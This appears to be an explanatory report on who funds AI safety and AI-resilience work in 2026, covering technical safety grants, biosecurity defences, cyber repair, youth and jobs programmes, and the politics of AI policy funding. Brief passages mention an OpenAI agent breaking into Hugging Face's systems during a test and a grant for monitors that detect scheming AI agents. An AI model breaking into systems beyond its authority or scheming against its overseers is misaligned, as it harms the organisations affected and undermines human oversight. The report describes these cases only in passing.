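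Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* describes a base grant of $108 million and a further $52 million that depends on how well hiring goes and how much computing the work needs. The base grant includes a small budget for Resolution to grant to other researchers. Coefficient is the only funder so far.

Coefficient Giving has put a smaller sum into theoretical work by Jacob Tsimerman, a University of Toronto mathematician who won the Fields Medal in July 2026. He first announced a move to OpenAI. In September, he instead founded the Mathematical AI Safety Institute with Andrew Critch of the University of California, Berkeley, according to Jackson in *Ich habe Angst um unsere Sicherheit*. The institute wants to develop precise, reusable methods for quantifying AI risks. Hemmadi (2026) reported in *Fields-winning Canadian math researcher launches AI safety institute*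 that it will bring up to 30 mathematics professors to the San Francisco Bay Area for a semester, where they can learn from people who build advanced models.

The institute's first semester begins in January 2027, so the initial $10 million has so far produced only a plan and interest from some very good mathematicians. They may work on the parts of the problem that make good mathematics, even if other parts matter more for safety. Close contact with AI developers may help with this, and the institute intends to work with OpenAI and other companies. It is still looking for more donors.

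FAR.AI is more established and has a more varied programme. Since 2022 it has published research on how to break AI systems and how to understand what happens inside them, and it found that even systems with superhuman abilities can have critical weaknesses. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) describes funding committed in 2025 that will let the organisation grow from 15 researchers to more than 30. The money will also pay for fellowships, more workshops and a technical governance team that will look for ways to verify AI developers' safety claims.

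The five funders that FAR.AI names are fewer than five independent sources, though it presents the grants as a sign of independence because they come from several funders. The five are Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences, the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), the AI Safety Fund and Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Coefficient also funds the Georgetown centre, and the AI Safety Fund has received money from Schmidt Sciences and from Jaan Tallinn, SFF's main donor.

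FAR.AI says its work has influenced safety practices at major AI companies, but the announcement gives no example. One of its goals for 2028 is three to five major technical breakthroughs. A funder will struggle to check whether it met this goal, because researchers rarely agree on what counts as a breakthrough until years later.

Coefficient's other large technical grant of 2026 is the one to Redwood Research, of more than $70 million over two years.

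### University projects and pooled funds

Academic programmes spread much smaller sums over many more people. In February 2025 Schmidt Sciences announced $10 million for 27 projects, an average of about $370,000 each. Observer's *Eric Schmidt’s $10 Million Bet on A.I. Safety* (2025) describes some of them. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, is working on technology to reduce the risks of AI systems. Zico Kolter of Carnegie Mellon University studies why an attack designed for one model often works on another. Daniel Kang of the University of Illinois tests whether AI agents can carry out cyberattacks.

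Schmidt Sciences also gives its grantees computing support and access to AI models. Without these, academics risk studying obsolete systems. Michael Belinsky, the programme's head at the time, said it wanted to avoid solving the problems of GPT-2, a model from 2019. Companies decide whether to apply the results. Kang told Observer that the major labs would, with luck, use academic work to test their models properly and report what they found. Kolter's research may reach a developer more easily than most academics' work does, because he sits on OpenAI's board.

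The Alignment Project, the pooled fund run by the UK AI Security Institute, has many backers besides OpenAI, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon's cloud computing division, Schmidt Sciences and the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund (AISTOF). The fund stands at more than £27 million, according to Manifund, but there is no published breakdown by backer. OpenAI's $7.5 million is roughly a fifth of the total. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* says the company contributed because some ideas are easier to pursue outside frontier AI companies.

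A government selection process is a sensible answer to the worry that companies will fund only research that suits them, but it depends on the government keeping people who can judge the proposals. The institute's alignment team ran the project, with some of the money coming from philanthropy. Several of the team's members have since left for Resolution, which is also philanthropically funded.

The AI Safety Fund started in late 2023 with a similar mix of money and more than $10 million. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI contributed through the Frontier Model Forum, their industry body, alongside Tallinn, Schmidt Sciences and two other foundations. In 2025, the fund gave more than $5 million to 11 projects chosen from over 100 proposals, as Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* reports. Judging by their titles, about seven of the 11 are tests or measurements:

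- Morgan State University is comparing how well people carry out cybersecurity work with and without AI tools.
- SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is testing whether AI agents can carry out tasks that could enable large-scale harm.
- Nemesys Insights is building a test and running a human study on industrial control systems, the computers that operate equipment such as pumps and power stations.

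The other grants include one to Apollo Research for monitors that detect when an AI agent is scheming, and one to the California Institute of Technology for software that spots proteins designed to imitate dangerous ones.

The fund now appears to be closing. The Meridian Institute, the outside organisation that first managed it, announced its own closure in June 2025, and the Forum took over. Manifund found no new grantees in 2026, and the Forum is reserving the remaining money for narrowly defined projects on urgent problems. The industry's joint fund has become less active in the same year that Coefficient expects to commit a hundred times as much money. AI companies still support outside research, for example through the Alignment Project, but closing the fund would remove a joint source of money for independent tests of their own models.

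### From measuring danger to reducing it

In 2024 an outside analyst spent a few hours sorting Open Philanthropy's public grants. The analyst took the grants filed under risks from advanced AI, removed policy work and assigned the rest to research areas, usually by the grant's name. Technical safety grants for 2024 totaled $28 million by that point, and 68% of the money was for evaluations and benchmarks. Most of those grants came from a single call for proposals on tests of language models.

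The fall in other technical funding was steep:

| Year | Technical safety grants, excluding evaluations |
|---|---|
| 2022 | $62.1 million |
| 2023 | $43.4 million |
| 2024 (projected) | $10.8 million |

The analyst complained that very little of the money went directly into making AI systems safe. Evaluations might give people an excellent understanding of how dangerous systems emerge, the analyst argued, but that would not stop companies from building such systems or make anyone act once they existed.

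These figures are rough. The analyst acknowledged errors, and a grant's name can be a poor guide to what it funded. The analyst also compiled the figures before the year ended, from a public database that leaves some grants out. Coefficient's own total for 2024, which also covers security and field-building, is $168 million, six times the analyst's figure.

Even so, Open Philanthropy conceded in October 2025 that it had been slow to act on the view that more capable AI made technical safety research more valuable, and that it was now "playing catch-up". It said it was glad that AISTOF had been funding such work independently in the meantime.

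Evidence of a dangerous ability can lead a developer to act, which weakens the complaint that evaluations change nothing. Anthropic restricted access to Mythos Preview because of what the model could do. The evidence that mattered was mostly the model's success at finding and exploiting flaws in real software, since the Cybench benchmark could no longer distinguish it from its predecessor. Funders who want tests to affect decisions therefore have to keep paying for new ones.

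The large grants of 2026 suggest that the balance has shifted towards research on making AI safe. Coefficient has publicised four of them, and more than three quarters of the money is for such research, at Resolution, Redwood and Tsimerman's institute. The rest is for Epoch. Without the conditional part of Resolution's money, the share is almost three quarters. Four publicised grants are not a fair sample of Coefficient's giving, and nobody has repeated the 2024 analysis for the full list. There is less evidence for 2025. Coefficient's combined total for technical safety, security and field-building doubled that year, and FAR.AI's expansion fits the same pattern, but the total does not separate tests from other research.

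### Why computing takes more of the budget

Theoretical research once cost little beyond salaries, but Resolution expects most of its impact to come from automation, in which AI systems try out proofs, write code and run experiments under human direction. Developers charge for this by the token, a fragment of text that a model reads or writes, and a system that explores many ideas at once uses tokens very quickly. Resolution also needs specialised chips for small and medium-sized experiments, though it does not plan any large training runs. If the approach works, it wants to raise at least ten times its initial target of $100–150 million.

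If Resolution reaches 80 staff and receives the whole grant, it will have about $2 million per employee. Its salaries are well above the nonprofit norm, but a large share of the money will be left for computing unless the grant has to last many years.

Testing has also become more expensive. In the main Cybench runs of 2024, an AI system had at most 15 steps to solve a task and could read only 6,000 tokens at a time. Outside testers asked Mythos Preview to carry out a simulated attack on a company network that would take an expert more than ten hours. Its results were still improving when it reached the token limit. A tester who cannot afford a higher limit will underestimate what the model can do and may declare it safer than it is.

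Coefficient Giving now encourages its grantees to ask for larger computing budgets, and for higher salaries so they can compete for staff. Some of the computing money will go to the companies whose systems the researchers are trying to make safe, because those companies sell access to the best models. Larger budgets may not be enough to get access to the strongest models. Resolution expects developers to hold some of these back from general release and share them only with organisations that have strong security, which a small university group would struggle to afford.

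## What has been funded to protect people and institutions from AI-enabled harm?

Some defences work the same way whether or not the threat involves AI. A respirator filters out a virus whether it came from a bat or was designed by a terrorist with a chatbot's help, and fixing a flaw in a hospital's software stops both human and automated intruders from exploiting it.

Donors have paid for a range of these defences, and the evidence behind them is uneven. Wastewater sequencing has detected real infections. Air-cleaning equipment removes pathogens in controlled tests, but there is little proof yet that it prevents illness in ordinary buildings. Software that screens DNA orders can catch dangerous sequences in tests, though nobody can count the attacks it has deterred. The newest programmes, on young people and jobs, have only a theory of change, a plausible chain of steps from the grant to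 the intended result.

### What the biosecurity money is for

By September, Coefficient Giving had committed more than $150 million to biosecurity for 2026, more than five times the 2024 total. Its *Request for Proposals* (2026), which closed in May, had forecast more than $100 million for the whole year. Not all of this money pays for physical defences, as the call also invited proposals for advocacy, training, tests of AI models' biological abilities, and software that spots misuse of chatbots.

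One of Coefficient's main interests is equipment that greatly reduces the number of pathogens people breathe in. Such equipment would help in a pandemic that spreads like flu, or if a pathogen were everywhere in the environment. The second scenario is the fear about mirror bacteria, which are hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of the molecules in existing organisms.

The OpenAI Foundation has similar priorities. Zaremba writes that it will favour "pathogen-agnostic" defences, which work even when the pathogen isn't known in advance, because AI could help people create many kinds of pathogen. A stockpile of smallpox vaccine, by contrast, protects only against smallpox and similar viruses. The programme will also prepare for natural outbreaks, according to Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation's $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026). The same equipment serves both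 purposes, so no clear line separates funding for AI resilience from funding for ordinary pandemic preparedness.

### Screening DNA orders

Screening software at companies that make DNA compares each order with the sequences of known pathogens and toxins. If it finds a match, staff can check who the customer is and refuse the order.

Unlike the other main biological defences, screening depends on knowing what to look for. An AI design tool can propose a protein that acts like a toxin but has a different sequence, which a simple comparison may miss. SecureDNA, a free screening service, tries to catch these by predicting millions of variants that would still work and checking orders against those as well. Other developers are working on function-based screening, which tries to predict what a sequence would do, even if it resembles nothing on the list.

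The Survival and Flourishing Fund has given SecureDNA a grant to make its screening more robust against AI-designed sequences. *GCBR Organization Updates, October 2025* (Tessa and Anemone, 2025), a newsletter in which biosecurity groups report on their own work, does not give the grant's size. The same issue describes a study co-written by IBBIS, a Geneva nonprofit that develops screening standards. The study found that screening software can detect AI-designed proteins only after it is patched. Upkeep is likely to be a continuing cost, because new design tools may expose new gaps.

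Sentinel Bio, a philanthropic fund, has paid for several other parts of the system. It completed a project to identify every company that sells custom gene-length DNA. In 2026 it supported Fourth Eon Bio, which is building function-based screening tools, and a project to write a standard for customer checks that outsiders can audit. *GCBR Organization Updates, July 2026* (2026) lists these grants, again without the amounts.

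A customer whom one DNA company turns away can try another that does not screen. Sentinel Bio has a project on how DNA companies might share information, which could help those that already screen, but it would not help with companies that choose not to. For that reason, Sentinel Bio's leaders joined the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic in an open letter asking for mandatory screening.

### Detecting outbreaks by sequencing

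A PCR test, like those used for Covid-19, detects a particular stretch of genetic material, so somebody has to identify the pathogen first. Metagenomic sequencing reads all the DNA and RNA in a sample. Software then searches the results for sequences that resemble dangerous viruses, carry marks of genetic engineering or are becoming more common. In principle this could reveal a virus that nobody has seen before, even one that spreads widely before it makes people ill.

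Pathogens are difficult to detect because they make up a tiny share of the sample. In wastewater, ribosomal RNA from bacteria often accounts for more than 60% of the sequences, according to Blueprint Biosecurity's *Pathogen-Agnostic Biothreat Detection*. Finding a rare virus therefore takes a great deal of sequencing. Many existing analysis methods were also built for samples from single patients and become slow and expensive when handling billions of fragments.

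Open Philanthropy (2024) recommended $4 million over three years in general support for SecureBio, the main grantee. Good Ventures' *SecureBio — Nucleic Acid Observatory* (2025) records another $3.43 million for SecureBio's early-warning project, to expand sequencing and develop better methods. In October 2025, SecureBio reported a "major grant" for the project, and Open Philanthropy said it had expanded its funding, but neither disclosed the amount.

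SecureBio's results are the most concrete of any grantee in this area. Tessa and Anemone (2026), in *GCBR Organization Updates, June 2026*, relay these figures from SecureBio:

- The wastewater network had detected measles 21 times. In one case it identified a single infection in an area of more than a million people.
- The fastest detection took seven days from start to finish, and SecureBio saw a way to cut this to three.
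- AI models had reduced the amount of human review by about 80%.
- A separate programme had collected more than 16,000 nasal swabs in one respiratory season and found four coronavirus strains and over a dozen types of rhinovirus, a common cause of colds.

Detecting a single measles case among a million people is impressive, but measles is a familiar virus with a known sequence, so the result is good evidence of sensitivity and much weaker evidence that the system would detect an engineered virus. Speed also matters, because an outbreak that doubled every three days would grow about fivefold during a seven-day detection process and only twofold during a three-day one. Even an early warning can save lives only if a health authority trusts it enough to act.

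In October 2025, Coefficient Giving named metagenomic sequencing among the subjects it especially wanted to fund. In the 2026 call, it put sequencing outside its core priorities and warned applicants that such proposals were much less likely to succeed. It gave no reason in the call, but it may think that SecureBio already has the money it needs.

Blueprint Biosecurity, another nonprofit, has since offered up to $5 million for better sequencing methods, with a strong preference for projects that produce results within a year. Some of this money may come from Coefficient, which had recently recommended a grant to Blueprint for grantmaking. SecureBio helped write Blueprint's call and may supply reviewers. Blueprint makes the final decisions and requires reviewers with a conflict of interest to step aside, but the leading grantee in a small field still helps define what others can apply for.

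### Respirators for essential workers

A respirator catches particles whatever they contain, so it needs no adjustment for a new pathogen. If electricity and water workers can breathe safely, they can keep going to work while scientists develop a vaccine. Reusable models with replaceable filters suit a stockpile because one mask lasts through a long emergency.

Coefficient Giving supports ProEquip, which works on stockpiling respirators for workers who run critical infrastructure. *GCBR Organization Updates, July 2026* reports a new general support grant to ProEquip but no amount. For a rough sense of scale, Longterm Wiki's *Convergent Research — Biosecurity Projects*, a copy of the funder's record, lists a $400,000 grant in October 2023 for work on protective equipment, germicidal light and disease surveillance combined.

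Neither grant has reported results, such as how many respirators are in storage or how many workers could use them. The basic case for respirators is still strong because laboratories can measure how well a filter works, but it is harder to know whether thousands of people will wear their masks properly for weeks. Coefficient's suggested projects for applicants in 2026 included a very cheap device that measures particles inside a respirator while someone wears it.

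### Cleaning indoor air

Filters remove particles from the air, whereas germicidal light and certain vapours disable the pathogens in those particles without removing them. Open Philanthropy's *Request for Information* explains that ultraviolet-C light damages a pathogen's genetic material so that it cannot multiply. The wavelength in common use, 254 nanometres, also harms human skin and eyes. Far-UVC, at around 222 nanometres, appears to disinfect equally well with far less harm, so a lamp could stay on while people are in the room. Vapours such as triethylene glycol settle into airborne droplets and inactivate the pathogens there.

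None of these methods depends on which virus is spreading. *Exploring Far-UVC*, a summary of a 266-page report by Blueprint Biosecurity, describes one study in which far-UVC lamps cleaned the air as effectively as replacing all of it 184 times an hour. The usual US recommendation is at least five air changes an hour, and operating rooms need 20. The study's result is among the most favourable, and data from ordinary buildings were not yet available. *Are Far-UVC Interventions Overhyped?*, which discusses an analysis by the charity adviser Founders Pledge, found germicidal light promising but its long-term safety, cost and real-world effect uncertain.

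Open Philanthropy's *Biosecurity & Pandemic Preparedness* lists $754,525 for a far-UVC study at the University of Pretoria but includes no findings. Coefficient's 2026 call included filters and disinfectant vapours in its core priorities, but not ultraviolet light or sequencing.

Testing whether clean air prevents disease is hard because people also catch infections at home, on trains and in restaurants. A trial that cleans the air in one office changes only part of its workers' exposure, so trials may need many buildings and a long time to detect any difference in sickness.

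A much larger fund now plans to pay for such trials. Intercept's *Ending respiratory infections* introduces a $500 million initiative whose backers include the payments company Stripe, Anthropic, the OpenAI Foundation and Bill Gates, with further support from Coefficient Giving. Intercept wants evidence for air cleaning as strong as the evidence from the final trials regulators require for a drug. It also plans to develop a shot, pill or spray that protects against many respiratory viruses at once.

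Intercept argues that neither technology would be enough alone, and a simple calculation supports this. Suppose each infected person would infect three others if nobody had protection, near the top of the range for seasonal viruses. The outbreak shrinks only if that number falls below one.

1. A drug that blocks 90% of infections, taken by 60% of people, protects 54% of the population. Each case then leads to 3 × 0.46 = 1.38 new ones, so the virus keeps spreading.
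2. Air cleaning that removes 75% of infectious particles in half of the places where people infect each other might cut transmission by 37.5%. The number falls to 1.38 × 0.625 = 0.86, and the outbreak dies out.

The margin for error is small. Intercept's minimum target for the drug is to prevent 75% of infections with symptoms. If it blocked 75% of all infections and everything else stayed the same, each case would still lead to 1.03 new ones, and the virus would keep spreading. An engineered virus could also spread faster than a seasonal one. Intercept is aiming for air cleaning in more than half of the indoor spaces that matter, but it notes that fire sprinklers have reached only about 40% of commercial buildings in the United States.

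Not all of the $500 million should be counted as money for AI resilience, because Intercept's main purpose is to end colds and flu, with protection against pandemics as an additional benefit. Intercept will make investments as well as grants, and it does not state how much each backer gave. Still, it shows that some of the most useful money for this kind of defence may come from people who mainly want to prevent common illnesses.

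### Finding software flaws and repairing them

A small hospital or rural water utility may have nobody whose main job is security, and often cannot switch off old equipment to update it. The problem for volunteer-run software is that no single user has much reason to pay for repairs. Companies worldwide build these free, open-source components into their products, and everyone benefits when a volunteer repairs one.

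Zaremba expects the OpenAI Foundation to spend significant sums on organisations that lack the means to deploy AI-ready defences quickly. The foundation also wants to prepare for security problems that only much more capable AI would create. But it has not yet named the recipients of its resilience grants, so it is unclear how much will go to repairs.

The AI Safety Fund's published cyber grants pay for measuring risks. One, listed by the Frontier Model Forum, funds an evaluation at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign of the risks from AI agents that can operate a computer. Studies like this may convince a utility that it has a problem, but they don't fix the problem.

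As AI makes software flaws easier to find, repair is likely to become the bottleneck. A maintainer has to confirm that a reported flaw is real, write a fix and make sure it breaks nothing else. Then every organisation that uses the software has to install the new version. AI can help with much of this, but a careful maintainer will still want to understand a change before releasing it.

This is a strong argument for donors to pay maintainers and the people who install updates. Another tool for finding flaws could just add to the repair backlog, and attackers with a similar AI model may find the same flaws before anyone fixes them. Repair also has better evidence behind it than most resilience work, in the narrow sense that a correct fix, once installed, removes that particular flaw. It is harder to tell how many attacks the fix prevents.

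### Young people and chatbots

The OpenAI Foundation plans to start its work on young people with independent research. Families and schools are already deciding when children should use AI, but they know little about how it affects children's learning, development and relationships. The Foundation hopes to find out where AI helps, what risks it introduces and how both depend on circumstances. Zaremba wants the findings to shape safety standards for AI products in general and the choices schools and parents make.

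Good research on chatbots' effects on teenagers will be slow. If teenagers who talk to chatbots for hours a day are lonelier than their classmates, the chatbots may have made them lonely, or lonely teenagers may be more likely to seek out chatbots. To tell which explanation is right, researchers need to follow the same children over time or compare groups that differ only in their access to chatbots. By the time a study ends, the children may be using different products.

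The theory of change also depends on companies. A study can recommend that chatbots discourage emotional dependence, but only a developer or regulator can make that happen. The Foundation controls one of the largest developers, so it is better placed than most funders to get its findings used, if it is willing to press its own company when those findings are inconvenient.

### Jobs, and health in poorer countries

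The OpenAI Foundation's programme on economic disruption is called Jobs and Economic Futures. In *Economic Futures in the Age of AI*, Siddarth and Zaremba describe an initial $250 million for grants, partnerships and the Foundation's own work. They call it a commitment, but it is a pledge until the Foundation approves grants to specific recipients.

Part of the money will go to measuring AI's economic effects. Official statistics record wages and employment, but AI might benefit people through free digital services that don't count as income, or shift income from workers to company owners. The Foundation wants to support better labour data and models of how jobs change when AI takes over some of their tasks. It is also interested in simulating economies with many AI agents.

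Other grants will help people who lose work, for example through easier access to unemployment insurance or insurance that covers part of a fall in wages. Siddarth and Zaremba acknowledge that traditional retraining has a mixed record. They want to judge programmes by whether people end up with better and more stable work, which is a more demanding test than course completion.

The most ambitious part concerns a future in which wages make up much less of people's income. The Foundation may fund designs for public wealth funds, like those of Norway and Alaska, or for taxes that rise automatically when AI concentrates profits. These ideas still need to be developed, and a foundation could at most test them in a small trial. The programme expected to announce its first initiatives before the end of 2026.

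Coefficient Giving has approached the same disruption through global health. ASU's *Funding Opportunity*, a notice for researchers at Arizona State University, describes a $10–30 million funding call that closed in August 2026. The call excludes new AI tools for particular health problems. Coefficient asks, for instance, how poorer countries could adapt if AI disrupts their labour markets, what clinical trials and regulation they would need for medical advances to reach them, and whether health donors should change their priorities if AI transforms the world.

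Grants could range from less than $100,000 to more than $1 million. The call favours projects that could credibly lead to practical change, such as a new policy or institution. This criterion is a sensible way to choose between proposals, but it does not show that any of them will work.

### Company programmes that look like philanthropy

OpenAI the company runs its own resilience programmes, which are easy to confuse with the Foundation's. The largest is Daybreak for Frontline Defenders, a $1 billion cyberdefence offer from September 2026 that includes subsidised access to OpenAI's security tools. The Straits Times reports that the offer will go first to water utilities, electricity grid operators, state and local governments, community banks and nonprofits in the United States, and later to partner countries.

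Charities would want to reach these organisations, and many of them could benefit. But unlike a grant, a subsidised product cannot pay for a utility to hire an engineer or replace an old controller, and the utility may face the full price when the subsidy ends. OpenAI also gains potential customers. It made the offer less than two months after one of its AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test.

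Rosalind Biodefense works in a similar way. OpenAI announced in *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* that it would sponsor access to GPT-Rosalind, a restricted life sciences model, for vetted developers of tools such as outbreak detection and DNA screening. At the same time, it opened the model to selected government partners. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory is exploring using it to design medical countermeasures, and the vaccine coalition CEPI plans to use it to speed up vaccine development.

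The partners' statements describe what they hope to do, so there are no results to judge yet. Faster analysis is only useful if health services can act on it, and public funding for them may fall. Buntz (2026), in *OpenAI launches Rosalind Biodefense*, notes that the US budget request for 2027 would cut $356 million from the federal office for health emergencies and abolish a programme that prepares hospitals for them. If Congress agreed, the cut would be more than twice what Coefficient had committed to biosecurity in 2026 by September.

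OpenAI also gives some cash. Its *New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age* (2026) presents 14 projects, chosen from more than 400 responses, that share $1 million in funding and up to $1 million in credits for using OpenAI's models. The cash averages about $71,000 per project. Nine projects are mainly about economic opportunity and five about resilience. In one of the five, the Nuclear Threat Initiative will study how countries could legally share sensitive information about AI and biological risks. Each project runs for six months, and the results are due in 2027.

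## What policy work has been funded, and does it matter whose money it is?

Donors cannot make rules, so some of their AI risk funding goes to people who advise governments, work inside them or campaign for new laws.

Open Philanthropy's *Our AI governance grantmaking so far* opens with a success from nuclear security. As the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, the Carnegie and MacArthur foundations paid for a task force on nuclear proliferation. Ash Carter, later US defence secretary, wrote a report for it with several colleagues. Carnegie's president arranged for them to present it to Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar, and Carter stayed afterwards to help the senators' staff draft a bill. By 2013 the resulting programme had dismantled or eliminated 7,616 warheads.

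Open Philanthropy picked this case because it worked, and accepts that it may never fund anything as effective. The case also helps explain why policy grants are contentious. Two foundations paid for an expert's report, and that expert later helped write a law.

### Think tanks, fellows and campaigners

Between 2015 and 2020, Open Philanthropy made 37 grants that were at least partly for AI governance, meaning the laws, norms and institutions that shape how people develop and use AI. It made 17 of them in 2020. By its own rough estimate, 22 were almost entirely for governance. The others also paid for things such as technical research, and one of those went to OpenAI in 2017, when it was still a nonprofit. Much of the early money paid for research into which policies to pursue, because Open Philanthropy often couldn't tell whether policy changes such as tighter regulation would make things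 better or worse.

In 2019, Coefficient Giving made a grant to Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), which compiles data on AI investment, computer chips and government policy. It has also funded two think tanks, RAND and the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), to study how to secure AI hardware and model weights. Weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and anyone who steals them can run the model without its developer's safeguards. Some of this work sets out who might try to steal weights and how. Other work examines enforcement mechanisms built into chips, which might, for example, stop a chip from working for an unlicensed buyer.

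Other grants put experts inside government. The Horizon Fellowship pays people for one to two years while they work full-time in Congress, an executive agency or a Washington think tank. According to Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a recommendation to donors, every fellow who had completed the programme stayed in policy or public service. That is good retention, but many of them probably wanted such a career before they applied, and it doesn't show that policy improved.

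The Astralis Foundation's grantees outside the United States include the European Union team of the Institute for Law & AI, the Singapore AI Safety Hub and the Simon Institute for Longterm Governance, according to Manifund. Astralis gave more than $30 million to over 15 grantees in its first 18 months and is now looking into oversight of AI companies.

Several advocacy groups and think tanks appeared in Washington in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT. Matsakis (2023), in *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington*, traced where some of their money came from:

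- The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy got its funding from Rethink Priorities, a think tank to which Open Philanthropy had given $2.7 million for research on AI governance.
- Americans for Responsible Innovation relied entirely on one of its co-founders, the entrepreneur Eric Gastfriend.
- The Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute had anonymous donors from technology and finance. It said it had already met two dozen lawmakers.

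The Center for AI Safety, an Open Philanthropy grantee, had also just registered its first federal lobbyist.

### What each kind of donor may pay for

US tax law treats research, lobbying and campaigning differently. Lobbying means trying to influence specific legislation, either by contacting lawmakers and their staff or by urging the public to contact them. Campaigning means helping or opposing a candidate for office.

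| Who is spending | Lobbying | Election campaigns |
|---|---|---|
| Private foundation, such as Good Ventures | Penalty tax on money meant for lobbying | Prohibited |
| Public charity, such as a university or most think tanks | Allowed up to a limit | Prohibited |
| Social welfare organisation, or 501(c)(4) | Unlimited | Allowed if it is not the main activity |
| Super PAC (a political committee that may raise unlimited sums) | Not its purpose | Unlimited advertising, without coordinating with candidates |
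| Individual | Unlimited | Capped gifts to candidates, unlimited gifts to super PACs |

Most public charities can choose a sliding scale for their lobbying limit. They may spend 20% of the first $500,000 of their annual charitable budget on lobbying, 15% of the next $500,000, 10% of the next $500,000 and 5% of the rest, up to a total of $1 million a year. A think tank with a budget of $3 million can spend $300,000 on lobbying, while one with $100 million can spend only $1 million. At most a quarter of the allowance may go on appeals to the public. A foundation may give general support to a charity that does some lobbying, provided it does not earmark the money for lobbying.

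Many ways of influencing policy don't count as lobbying. A report can take a position on a bill if it sets out the facts fully and fairly enough for readers to reach their own conclusions. An expert may advise a congressional committee that has made a written request for help. Charities may try to persuade an agency to change a regulation. This exemption is particularly useful for AI because the US Commerce Department sets the detailed export controls on advanced chips by regulation.

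The rules help explain why foundations have paid for so many think tanks and fellowships and so few campaigns. Even legal grants can be awkward for an institution to make. The Long-Term Future Fund's outgoing managers said the fund closed in August partly because of friction over grants for policy-adjacent work.

Companies and individuals have more freedom than foundations. Anthropic has given $40 million this year, in two gifts, to Public First Action, a 501(c)(4) that campaigns for AI safeguards. When it made the first gift, Anthropic argued that few organised efforts existed to mobilise people who understood the stakes, while "vast resources" had gone to political organisations on the other side. Anthropic (2026) said when announcing the second that neither gift may be used to influence an election.

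This restriction is weaker than it sounds, because Public First Action can use Anthropic's money for public education and leave other donors' money free for elections. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* calculates that at least $5.5 million from other donors had already passed through the group to super PACs. Although Public First Action lists accountability and transparency as its top AI policy issue, voters cannot find out who supplied that money, because a 501(c)(4) does not have to name its donors as a super PAC does.

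Employees can also give directly to candidates. Transformer's *AI safety’s ‘hard money’ may be its secret weapon in the midterms* counted more than $880,000 from Anthropic's staff by the end of March 2026, an average of over $12,500 per donor, and more than $300,000 from OpenAI's staff. These sums are small next to super PAC budgets, but candidates can spend them on whatever their campaigns need most, including staff.

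### Why a policy group cares who pays

A policy group needs politicians to trust its motives, and they may look up its donors before reading its report. Funding sources matter less for work such as a mathematical proof about AI, which is equally valid whoever paid for it. Coefficient Giving argues that right-of-centre policy groups benefit from having recognisably right-of-centre donors, and groups working on European policy from having recognisably European ones. Good Ventures turns down some grants that Coefficient considers outstanding, and Coefficient says that some conservative groups working on AI policy may be a poor fit for Good Ventures.

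Many of Coefficient's top grantees want less than half of their money to come from any single source. A group that has raised $1 million elsewhere might then accept almost $1 million from Good Ventures but no more, so each extra dollar from another donor allows Good Ventures to add about a dollar. Coefficient has sometimes formally offered to match other donors' gifts one for one.

For these reasons, and because it thinks the whole field is underfunded, Coefficient estimates that it can typically offer outside donors grants 2 to 5 times as cost-effective as the least promising AI safety grants that Good Ventures still makes. Coefficient published the estimate in October 2025, in an article inviting people who could give at least $250,000 a year to ask for its advice. The article included no calculation, and Coefficient had an obvious reason to be optimistic about what those donors could achieve.

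A simple model shows that the range is still plausible. Suppose a dollar given to a policy group does *v* times as much good as Good Ventures' marginal dollar.

1. The outside donor's dollar achieves *v*.
2. It also allows Good Ventures to move a dollar from a marginal grant to this group, which gains *v* − 1.
3. The donor's dollar is therefore responsible for 2*v* − 1 in total.

The total is 2 if *v* is 1.5 and 5 if *v* is 3, so Coefficient's whole range could come from grants 1.5 to 3 times as good as Good Ventures' marginal ones, which is not an extraordinary claim. But the bonus disappears if the group is no better than those marginal grants, or if Good Ventures would not increase its gift. Coefficient also made the estimate before its own spending rose steeply in 2026, and that spending may have paid for some of the opportunities it had in mind.

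More donors do not necessarily bring more points of view. Coefficient's partnerships team was advising over 20 donors on AI safety when it published the estimate. If they all follow its recommendations, a group's supporters will look more varied even though the same staff chose the grants. A conservative donor who follows Coefficient's advice may help a conservative group's reputation, but does little to correct Coefficient's mistakes. Coefficient recognises the need for independent judgement, and has welcomed the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund and Longview Philanthropy as separate sources of advice.

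### Have a few donors gained too much influence?

In October 2023, Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. According to the summary in Lazzaro (2023), *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*, the three senators helping Senate majority leader Chuck Schumer prepare AI legislation each had a fellow working on AI or a closely related subject. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who had just helped unveil a plan for licensing AI, also had a fellow, who had come straight from OpenAI.

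Many of Politico's sources saw a conflict of interest. Critics also feared that a focus on long-term dangers would distract Congress from rules that would restrain technology companies immediately. Matsakis argued more mildly that lawmakers would need to hear from people outside the circle of new think tanks, which disagreed on some details but shared a preoccupation with AI displacing humans as the most powerful force on the planet.

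Later criticism focused on chip exports. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* describes a Horizon fellow whose work at the House Foreign Affairs Committee included supporting export controls. Senator Jim Banks hosted another fellow and introduced a bill to give American customers priority over foreign ones for the best chips. Banks's office did not say whether the fellow had helped with the bill. The sequence suggests the fellow may have influenced it, but a senator already worried about China has good reason to want a fellow who understands chips.

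The evidence of influence is better for RAND. Its chief executive, Jason Matheny, told an internal meeting in October 2023 that RAND's analyses had informed new export controls and a forthcoming White House action on AI. A funder would count that as success, but a critic could cite it as proof of undue influence. People who think the policy was right will worry less about who paid for the analysis.

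Horizon replies that it takes no policy positions, does not screen applicants for ideology and leaves fellows' work to their hosts. Its placements are consistent with this. By the Washington Examiner's count, Horizon had put nine fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones, and the conservative Heritage Foundation had recruited fellows too. Some fellows have published essays against the more apocalyptic arguments about AI.

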